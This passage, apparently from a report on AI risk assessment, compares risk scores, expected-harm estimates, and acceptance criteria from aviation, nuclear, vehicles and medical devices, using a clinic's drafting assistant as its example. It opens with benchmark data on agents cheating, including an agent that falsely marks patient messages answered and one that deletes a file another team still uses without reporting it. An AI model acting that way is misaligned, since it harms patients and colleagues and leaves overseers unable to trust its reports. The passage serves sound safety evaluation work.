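These figures are better suited to ranking than RPNs. They are proportions of runs, with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

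The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside that range but is also uncertain, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two. Choosing Astra over Sol because of a 0.3 percentage point difference would be rash.

The order may not hold on another test either. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and a Claude model had the lowest rate of taking them, 0%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a study of older models, found that simple changes to the prompt affected the results considerably, and concluded that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game. A model that ranks well on cheating also does not necessarily rank well on other risks. According to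 Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, which might matter more than cheating to a clinic whose agent reads messages from strangers.

Astra's first place doesn't show that a cheating rate of 0.8% is safe. Suppose the clinic gives an agent 10,000 patient messages a month to handle, and the agent cheats by marking a message as answered when nobody has replied. At 0.8%, 80 messages a month would go unanswered, and one of them might mention chest pain.

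The average may also hide a much higher rate of cheating on one kind of work. An agent that never cheated in 24 scenarios but cheated in 20% of runs in the twenty-fifth would average 0.8%. If the clinic's task resembled the twenty-fifth, the relevant rate would be 20%. Before relying on the average, the clinic should look for results from the scenarios closest to its own use, then test the agent on the clinic's tasks.

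The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some cases. Any test that relies on detecting cheating could have the same problem.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each cheat does. In a Gray Swan scenario described by Faisal, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it. In another setting, a cheat might only waste a few minutes. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs could be tolerable for a task where software checks every result and mistakes have no consequences, while 0.8% could be far too much for an agent that changes prescriptions. The clinic needs to know what a cheat would do there and who would catch it, which the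 ranking doesn't show.

### Using a ranking to direct work

Rankings are much better suited to deciding what to work on next. The clinic can't test and repair everything at once, and putting the work in the wrong order usually causes some delay, but the next round of tests can correct the mistake.

Testing should start with failures whose rank matters and is uncertain. The missed urgent symptom is one of these, because it can kill and its RPN could be anywhere from 80 to 280. The slow response came last under all three ways of sorting, so rating it more precisely would waste time. The clinic can also use the ranking to assign reviewers. For example, it might ask its most experienced clinicians to review the drafts most likely to contain a top-ranked failure.

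The ranking is only a starting point for deciding what to repair first, because it doesn't show how much work each repair would take or how many failures it would fix. A program that compares the name, drug and dose in each draft with the patient's record might take a week to write, and it would address both the wrong dose and the mixed-up records, which rank fourth and fifth. Improving replies for non-native speakers, the failure at the top of the list, might take months of work with patients. It would be reasonable to write the program first and start the longer project alongside it.

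The clinic should also spend a small part of its testing time on low-ranked failures picked at random. If it tests only the top of the list, it will keep correcting those scores but never find out if a low-ranked failure has the wrong score. For example, checking the names in drafts against patients' records for a month would show whether the occurrence rating of 1 is right for drafts that contain another patient's data.

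## Estimating harm instead of scoring it

The clinic can avoid most of the problems with multiplied ratings by multiplying the quantities that the ratings stand for. To do this, it needs to estimate how often each failure happens and how often the clinician misses it, and decide how much each outcome matters.

### Two failures in units of harm

Suppose a doctor reads all 10,000 drafts from one month. One misses an urgent symptom and 200, or 1 in 50, are unclear, so both failures are much rarer than the clinic guessed when it rated them. In a test with planted errors, clinicians let through 40% of the missed symptoms and 50% of the unclear replies. The clinic counts an unclear reply that reaches a patient as 1 unit of harm, and a missed urgent symptom that reaches a patient as 10,000 units. The expected harm per message is:

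- Missed urgent symptom: 1/10,000 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 0.4
- Unclear wording: 1/50 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.01

The missed symptom does 40 times as much harm as the unclear wording, although the clinic originally gave them almost the same RPN (162 and 168). Updating the ratings with the new rates makes the ranking worse, because the missed symptom then scores 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 and the unclear wording 3 × 5 × 8 = 120.

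The weight of 10,000 is a value judgement, and someone at the clinic may disagree with it, but they can work out how much the disagreement matters. The two failures tie when a missed symptom has a weight of 250, because 1/10,000 × 0.4 × 250 is also 0.01. Anyone who thinks one overlooked emergency is worse than 250 confusing replies should therefore put the missed symptom first, whatever weight they prefer. The severity ratings of 9 and 3 also involve a trade-off, but nobody can tell from the ratings what it is.

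The weight also has to be the average harm per unnoticed symptom. The clinic's severity rating describes the worst realistic effect, but some patients whose symptom goes unnoticed will call an ambulance anyway. If one in 100 patients with an unnoticed symptom dies and the rest come to no harm, a weight of 10,000 values a death at a million units.

Unlike RPNs, expected harms can be added. Over 10,000 messages, missed symptoms account for 4,000 units of expected harm and unclear wording for 100. Splitting a failure into three rows leaves the total unchanged. The clinic can also compare remedies. A second check that lowers the miss rate for urgent symptoms from 40% to 10% would prevent 3,000 units of harm a month, while halving the number of unclear drafts would prevent 50.

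The estimate is weak because the rate depends on a single missed symptom. One case in 10,000 drafts is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 (a 95% confidence interval). The expected harm could therefore be anything from 0.01 to 2.2, and at the bottom of that range the two failures have the same expected harm. The clinic should report the range along with the 0.4.

### Accidents too rare to count

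Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that nobody had seen. Their approach, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps that people can study separately. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the method's first large-scale use. The study combined fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster, with event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch according to whether each safety system works.

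Suppose a reactor loses its cooling water once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup systems fails once in 100 attempts. If the backups fail independently, all three failures coincide once in 10 million years. Engineers can test the backups even though they have never seen the accident. Assuming independence is risky, though, because one power cut might disable both backups.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) changes the approach to suit systems whose failures are hard to list in advance. Assessors go through what the AI can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. They consider how a model could cause harm through competence, such as by helping a poisoner with chemistry, or through incompetence, such as by giving a chemistry student dangerous advice. They then trace how the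 system's features could lead to harm, working both forwards from the features and backwards from the harm.

Assessors multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse does harm. They then choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, which gives a level of risk rather than a precise probability. Two risks in the same band can still differ greatly, as in any risk matrix. But the likelihood bands have stated odds, so evidence can show that an assessor chose the wrong band.

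### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' work on risk modelling, tries to estimate the quantities themselves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Their cybersecurity categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, have been common in the past or are likely to change with AI.
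2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
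6. Combine the estimates into a range of yearly damage.

As an invented example, suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $120 million. The marginal risk, the part that AI adds, is $70 million a year.

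SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation for the last step. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average when a few outcomes are extremely bad.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The scenarios also include ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The paper's indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities.

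The best models of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and models that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. More attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

These results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That one scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

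In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The humans also disagreed most about numbers and damage, which have no upper limit. The finding that AI raises risk in most scenarios is therefore easier to defend than any dollar figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

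The method may also underestimate rare disasters. Murray and colleagues explain that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not how much individual attacks vary. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, analysts should model those attacks separately. The method also leaves out the possibility that a higher success rate attracts more attackers.

A single total would hide much of this. Ziosi and colleagues warn against "premature closure" around simplified scores and note that risk management standards don't require assessors to reduce a risk to one number. An assessor could report the average damage, its range and the chance that it exceeds a stated amount, and list the scenarios the estimate leaves out.

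### Bayesian networks for shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states. Arrows link each variable to the variables that change its probabilities. Suppose half of the clinic's messages arrive on busy shifts, when clinicians let through 55% of missed symptoms, and half on quiet shifts, when they let through 25%. The overall rate is still 40%. If a missed symptom has reached a patient, the clinic can work backwards to calculate a 69% chance that the shift was busy.

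The network also helps when two safeguards share a weakness. If the clinic adds a second reader who is just as likely to miss a symptom, multiplying 40% by 40% gives a 16% chance that both miss it. But both readers are busy at the same times, so they both miss it about 30% of the time on busy shifts and 6% on quiet ones, or 18% overall. The error would be larger if the shared cause had a stronger effect.

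*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI model brings cyber risk close to an intolerable level. One variable might be the quality of the attack code the AI writes, with a probability that it reaches expert level. The probabilities come from test results, attack trends and expert opinion, and new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities for the others.

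Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a small set of observations, which matters less as test results accumulate. Suppose an expert thinks clinicians miss 40% of errors, and the clinic counts this opinion as four misses in ten cases. If clinicians then miss six of 30 planted errors, the combined estimate is (4 + 6) ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%.

Large networks need many probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, each of which may need its own estimate. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers changing tactics in response to a new defence. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks for a few thresholds. They use phishing to illustrate the idea and don't propose a definitive limit.

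SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, but a simple one in which the success of each step in an attack depends on the previous step and the AI's benchmark score. This works well for estimating the yearly damage from a particular attack. A network that includes more of the surrounding causes is better for working out which change in attackers, defences or AI would push the risk over a limit.

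### A cyber estimate from start to finish

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use SaferAI's approach to compare the cyber thresholds of different AI companies in terms of expected harm. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds and calculate each one's yearly harm as:

Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Without AI, the estimated harm from ransomware attacks on large companies is 50,000 attempts × a 0.5 success rate × $4 million per successful attack, or $100 billion. If AI adds 10% more attempts and 60% of those succeed, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The 60% comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs.

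The added harm from all ten kinds of crime totals $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an online interface (an API). Anterola and colleagues adjust this figure for other ways of releasing the model. The range in the table reflects only their uncertainty about how much damage cybercrime does without AI.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a downloadable copy | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
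| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion, a figure from a California law. The law applies that figure to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total, so it is only a rough reference point.

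The model's starting point is about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This comes from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up British and American victim surveys and also used spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never file a report. Most of the other inputs have much less behind them:

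| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage without AI | $500 billion | Outside estimate |
| Division of that damage among ten crimes | $12–100 billion each | Authors' assumption, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2–20% | Authors' assumption |
| Success of extra attacks on large companies | 60% | Simulated attack; its use for real attacks is an assumption |
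| Success of the other extra attacks | 0.1–30% | Authors' assumption |
| Effect of release conditions | From almost 0 to 2 times the public API | Authors' assumption |

Anterola and colleagues are confident in only one result, that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm. This holds across their whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime. But about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, for which they assumed the number of extra attacks. They calculate that even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion. The total is therefore a poor guide to the advanced hacking ability that the test measures.

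Under the proposal, extra safeguards apply when a model completes the whole simulated attack under fixed conditions often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero. This trigger is easier to defend than one based on the dollar total, because outsiders can repeat the test without agreeing on how much a data breach costs.

Some of the assumptions probably make the total too high. The total leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, who could use it to filter phishing messages and repair software. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, mostly from attacks on large companies. But the $18 billion depends on the 60% success rate. Anterola and colleagues take the probabilities of the separate steps from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and multiplying these gives only 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold gap and use the 60% rate.

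With the 8.4% rate and no added harm from common crimes, the total would be about $2.8 billion. If existing cybercrime damage were also at the bottom of its range, the total would fall to about $0.6 billion, below the reference point. This combination is unlikely, but it shows that varying one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is.

The estimate also assumes that only the extra attacks have the higher success rate, which probably makes the total too low. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, damage from ransomware attacks on large companies would rise from $100 billion to $132 billion. The added harm from that crime alone would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion.

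The low figure for vetted customers is the least reliable basis for a decision. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of its level with public access. Whether vetting achieves this depends on how often criminals pass the checks, take over a customer's account or steal the model. An auditor would have to measure those rates before a company could rely on the estimate.

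### Why the biological estimate has no number

Anterola and colleagues start their biological estimate with the same formula, using casualties instead of dollars. They don't fill it in, because no quantity in it has a usable record. The number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack of this kind succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. There may never be data to show that a biological estimate is wrong, whereas data on breaches will eventually contradict a wrong cyber estimate.

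Tests of AI models provide only part of the evidence needed to estimate harm. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. But an attacker also has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and release the pathogen. If one of these physical steps almost always fails, better answers from a model about the other steps hardly change the probability that the attack succeeds.

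That bottleneck may be weaker than it looks, because attackers can sometimes choose between several ways to complete a step. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. AI tools for designing experiments and automating laboratories may also make the physical steps easier. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the bottleneck as something to monitor rather than a lasting protection.

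Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory plans as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be due to chance. Outsiders can't repeat them. An earlier RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time.

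Having a varied group of experts estimate AI's effect on each step, especially the physical ones, would help most. The basic problem would remain, because the experts would still be judging attacks that have never happened. Withholding a number was the right decision, as long as nobody takes the missing number as a sign of low risk.

### What modellers agree and disagree about

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include developers of SaferAI's method, the Bayesian-network proposal and the adapted probabilistic risk assessment, so its support for further modelling is unsurprising and less informative than its account of the disagreements.

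The participants largely agreed that the field needs several risk models rather than one. Deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit may require a different model from choosing the best safeguard. Two models might also produce different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they prevent, which would be enough to choose between the safeguards. Matching rankings are less convincing when the models share inputs. For example, Anterola and colleagues take their model's structure and some of its probabilities from SaferAI, so the two models aren't independent.

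Participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should match particular scenarios. General benchmarks can also become too easy. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, one of SaferAI's two indicators, which left little room to measure further improvement. Participants generally wanted modellers to update their estimates after significant events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. They didn't agree on how often to update.

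Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can represent more of what happens in an attack, but it needs more data and more assumptions about how its parts affect one another. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Some participants thought extra detail would only create false confidence while the data remain so poor.

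Another dispute was over using language models as experts. Few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and their time is expensive. But a language model's estimates may reflect gaps in its training data, and asking an AI how dangerous AI is is somewhat circular. In SaferAI's comparison, a language model came close to human experts on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or the damage they do, so as a compromise, modellers could reserve human experts for the last two. The comparison covered only one scenario, however, and nobody knows whether the human estimates were right.

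Even a good estimate covers only the scenarios somebody chose to model, so participants suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. The clinic's figure of 4,100 units of harm a month should also be treated as a lower bound, because it leaves out four of the six failures the clinic listed and any it hasn't thought of. The clinic can use its estimates to justify checking for urgent symptoms before working on clearer wording, but not to claim that the assistant's total harm is below a limit.

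## Kinds of acceptance criteria and where their numbers come from

The clinic estimated that missed urgent symptoms and unclear wording together cause 4,100 units of harm a month. To decide whether it can accept that, it needs an acceptance criterion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a numerical limit on risk is only one kind. An owner might instead have to show that the risk is as low as practicable, that the technology is the best available, or that the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it.

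### Cut-offs on scores

Teams that use FMEA usually set a cut-off on the score. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 54 studies that listed failure modes or ranked risks. Of these, 48 set a cut-off for "high risk", but the cut-offs varied. Twenty-six studies used a limit on the RPN. The most common limit was "over 100", but only six studies chose it. Four chose "over 125", ten chose a limit below 100, and six chose 150 or more. Another 20 studies took the top of the list, such as the first ten failures or the top 20%.

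Bry and colleagues chose "at least 100" because it left nine of 38 failures, a manageable number to examine in detail. On the clinic's original ratings, the same rule flags worse replies for non-native speakers (240), unclear wording (168), the missed urgent symptom (162) and the wrong dose (100), but not another patient's data (72) or the slow response (14). The clinic would have to act on replies that make patients write again, but not on drafts that show another patient's diagnosis. If the rule were "over 100", the clinic wouldn't have to act on the wrong dose either.

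The cut-off does even worse with the rates the clinic later counted, because it then flags unclear wording (120) but not the far more harmful missed symptom (63).

A cut-off that flags a fixed share of the failures will always flag some, however safe the system is. One team in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review flagged the top 20% of 122 failures, or 25. When it repeated the analysis, it got 20 high-risk failures, none of which had been in the first group. With a fixed score as the cut-off, the number flagged depends on who does the rating, as it did for Shebl's two hospital teams. A Brazilian team applied the same cut-off at several sites and found 22 high-risk failures at one and 110 at another. This difference doesn't show the second site was more dangerous, and Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing RPNs between sites.

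A score cut-off is useful for sorting work. The clinic can set it at 150 if it has time to deal with three failures this month, or at 100 if it has time for four, but neither number measures how many patients come to harm.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour does refer to harm, and it applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it in three steps:

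1. Aircraft were having about 40 accidents per 10 million flight-hours. If faulty systems caused a tenth of them, that makes four.
2. Safety ought to improve, so the target for all systems together became less than one accident per 10 million hours.
3. A large aircraft might have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target by 100 gives one in a billion for each.

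Only the accident rate came from records. The tenth, the improvement and the 100 failure conditions were assumptions or choices. Using 1,000 failure conditions instead of 100 would have made the limit one in ten billion.

Dividing a total limit among failure conditions matters because their risks add up. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million hours. A single failure condition at its limit has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, but 100 of them would cause seven or eight accidents. An assessor who wants a limit for each failure mode of an AI system should likewise start from a total and divide it. If every row had the same fixed limit instead, splitting one failure into three rows would triple the harm the rule allows.

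*AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers apply such limits. They put each failure condition in one of five classes, from no effect on safety to catastrophic (at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft). Failures in worse classes must be rarer. A major failure may happen several times in the combined lives of a number of aircraft of one type, but nobody should expect a catastrophic one in the combined lives of all of them. The FAA began attaching numbers to these descriptions in 1982, when systems were becoming more complex, and it still wants engineers to use the numbers alongside their judgement.

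It also kept an older rule that involves no number. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

The clinic would struggle with that rule because the FAA counts two failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. A patient's chest pain is overlooked only if the model leaves it out of the draft and the clinician doesn't notice. But a clinician who has just read a fluent, reassuring draft may be less likely to spot the symptom than one who has read only the patient's message, so the two failures may not be independent. Before the clinic counts the clinician as a second line of defence, it should test whether seeing the draft makes clinicians miss more symptoms.

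### The UK's nuclear limits

British nuclear regulators base their criteria on the risk to an individual. According to Koessler and colleagues, they consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* explains the reasoning behind these figures. A working group of officials at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote it under their director general, J D Rimington.

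According to The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, the Executive compared the upper figure with the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident and asked for a stricter figure of one in 100,000 from new power stations. The comparison is debatable because most people who travel by road benefit from taking the risk, whereas somebody who lives beside a reactor may benefit no more from it than somebody 200 miles away.

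The Office for Nuclear Regulation traces its numerical targets for accidents to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements. The targets aren't legal limits, and operators don't have to use them, but inspectors judge each plant against them or an equivalent.

To use these figures, the clinic would need to know its deaths per patient per year. By its own count, 0.4 missed urgent symptoms get past the clinician each month, or 4.8 a year. Suppose one in 100 of those patients dies and the clinic has 20,000 patients. Each patient's yearly risk of death is then 4.8 × 0.01 ÷ 20,000, or 2.4 in a million, which lies between the two British figures. Because the count rests on a single missed symptom, the true risk could be anything from 0.06 to 13 in a million. Including wrong doses and the clinic's other failures would also raise the risk.

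Some patients can face a much higher risk than the average. If half the urgent messages come from 1,000 people with heart disease, their risk is 24 in a million, ten times the average. A limit meant to protect individuals should apply to the risk these patients face.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk between the two British figures is acceptable only once the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator lists the safeguards it could add, estimates what each would cost and how much risk it would remove, and adopts each one unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 court judgment about a death in a coal mine. British law doesn't set the ratio of cost to benefit at which the disproportion becomes gross.

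The clinic could apply the test to its idea of a second check for urgent symptoms, which would cut the miss rate from 40% to 10%:

- **Benefit:** 0.3 fewer missed symptoms a month, or 3.6 a year. If one in 100 would have led to a death, that is 0.036 deaths a year. At $5 million for each death prevented, the check is worth $180,000 a year.
- **Cost:** two minutes for each of 10,000 drafts, or 333 hours a month. At $90 an hour, that comes to $360,000 a year.

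An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the check because it costs twice what it is worth. Under ALARP, the clinic would probably have to introduce it, since a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. But this answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. The check is worth about $1 million a year at the highest rate compatible with the clinic's count, and about $4,500 at the lowest. An owner who wanted to avoid the expense could pick the lowest figure and argue that the cost was 80 times the benefit.

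Operators can use ALARP together with a numerical limit. In EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new reactor design, meeting the "broadly acceptable" figures helps show that the risk is ALARP but isn't enough on its own. A cheap safeguard may still be worth adding even when the risk is low.

### The EU's figure for automated vehicles

In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for vehicles entering the market. The figure is in a footnote and isn't binding. Manufacturers define their own criteria and may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking but didn't change the figure.

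The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, explains that the figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents. It acknowledges that the figure doesn't account for how competent, careful drivers perform or what current technology can do, although the rules call for manufacturers to consider both. Accident totals include crashes caused by drunk and exhausted drivers, so a vehicle could meet the limit and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The Centre suggests that manufacturers make their criteria stricter over time.

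Proving that a vehicle meets the figure is hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one death in 10 million hours, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take five and a half years to drive that many hours.

The Centre therefore describes other kinds of evidence. Manufacturers can simulate many traffic situations and weight each by how often it occurs, or replay recorded journeys with the current software. They can also break the limit into parts that are easier to test. Suppose a fatal crash requires both a sensor fault, which happens once in 10,000 hours, and a backup failure, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. Together they happen once in 10 million hours, but testers can measure each part in a reasonable time. As with the reactor's backup systems, the multiplication is valid only if the two failures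 are independent.

### At least as safe as the existing system

Regulators can also set the criterion by comparison, accepting a new system if it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a vehicle to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

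According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts put this into practice by relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. A proposed amendment to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to explain what they take a "competent and careful" driver to be. It would not treat any approach as better than the rest, so manufacturers would have a lot of room to choose the human driver their vehicles are compared with.

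The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, commented on draft rules for automated vehicles. It warned that a manufacturer could meet the criterion for automated valet parking and still make parking more dangerous if the comparison used decades-old national accident data for many kinds of vehicle. The Council asked for recent data from the same service and area, and for a criterion stricter than the current level of safety.

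For the clinic, the existing system is clinicians who write replies without the assistant. Suppose they miss an urgent symptom in one reply in 20,000. With the assistant, the rate is 0.4 in 10,000, or one in 25,000, so the assistant passes. But the clinicians' rate may include replies written at the end of a long shift. If rested clinicians miss only one in 50,000, the assistant fails against them. The clinic's current data can't distinguish these rates, because the assistant's estimated rate ranges from one in a million to one in 4,500.

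Comparing totals can also hide a transfer of risk. The assistant might reduce wrong doses for most patients while giving non-native speakers worse replies than before. The clinic should make the comparison for each group of patients as well as for all patients together.

### Best available technology, consent and the manufacturer's own criteria

Environmental regulators often require factories to use the best available technology for limiting pollution. Under such a rule, the clinic would test the models on the market with the same messages and choose the one that leads to the fewest missed symptoms. It wouldn't have to estimate deaths. However, in a young field even the best model may lead to too many missed symptoms.

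A consent criterion lets the people exposed to a risk decide whether to accept it. The clinic would tell patients that software drafts its replies, explain what can go wrong, and offer replies written entirely by a person. If those take a week longer, patients have little choice. Consent also can't cover people whom nobody asks, such as a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car.

Makers of medical devices set their own criteria under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, which Ziosi and colleagues mention. The standard doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management sets a policy for deciding what is acceptable, and the team turns it into criteria for the particular device. These must also cover harms whose probability nobody can estimate. Such criteria would be useful for failures caused by attackers.

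The team then estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk fails, the team first tries to change the design, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings and training last. If the risk still fails and the team can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the remaining risks together, to guard against accepting many small risks that add up to too much.

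Suppose the clinic's assistant counted as a medical device, and its maker decided that any failure that could kill must reach patients in fewer than one in 100,000 replies. Missed symptoms (one in 25,000) and wrong doses (one in 5,000) would both fail this criterion, but both would pass if the limit were one in 1,000. Under the standard, the maker should consider regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected, but the standard doesn't specify which limit to use. An auditor should ask what evidence the maker had for its criterion and whether it wrote the criterion before seeing the results.

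### Measurement, burden and abuse

The criteria require different evidence and leave different people exposed to risk. An owner can also make a poor system look acceptable in a different way under each one.

| Criterion | What the assessor must measure | Who is left with the risk | How an owner could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off | Nothing beyond the ratings | Anyone harmed by a low-scoring failure | Change a detection rating from 5 to 4, which takes the wrong dose from 100 to 80 |
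| Limit on probability | The rate of harm, however rare | Everyone exposed, and some far more than others if the limit is an average | Leave out failure modes, or assume that safeguards fail independently |
| ALARP | The cost and effect of each possible safeguard | People who are expensive to protect | Inflate the costs, or leave cheap safeguards off the list |
| At least as safe | Harm from the old and new systems under the same conditions | Groups who do worse although the total improves | Choose a poor or outdated comparison |
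| Best available technology | How the alternatives perform on the same test | People harmed by whatever the best product can't prevent | Define "available" to suit a product already bought |
| Consent | What people understood and whether they could refuse | People who agreed, and bystanders who didn't | Put the risk in terms of use that few people read |
| Manufacturer's own criteria | Whatever the criteria specify | Patients, while the manufacturer earns the revenue | Write a lenient limit, or write it after the tests |

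An owner would find it harder to exploit several criteria than one. The clinic could set a ceiling on the yearly risk to its most exposed patients that could not be exceeded to save money. Below the ceiling, it would add safeguards until the next one cost grossly more than its benefit was worth. It could also require that no group of patients do worse than before the assistant was introduced. If the risk to heart patients was already above the ceiling, inflating the cost of the second check would then not help the owner.

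## Arguments for and against a fixed threshold

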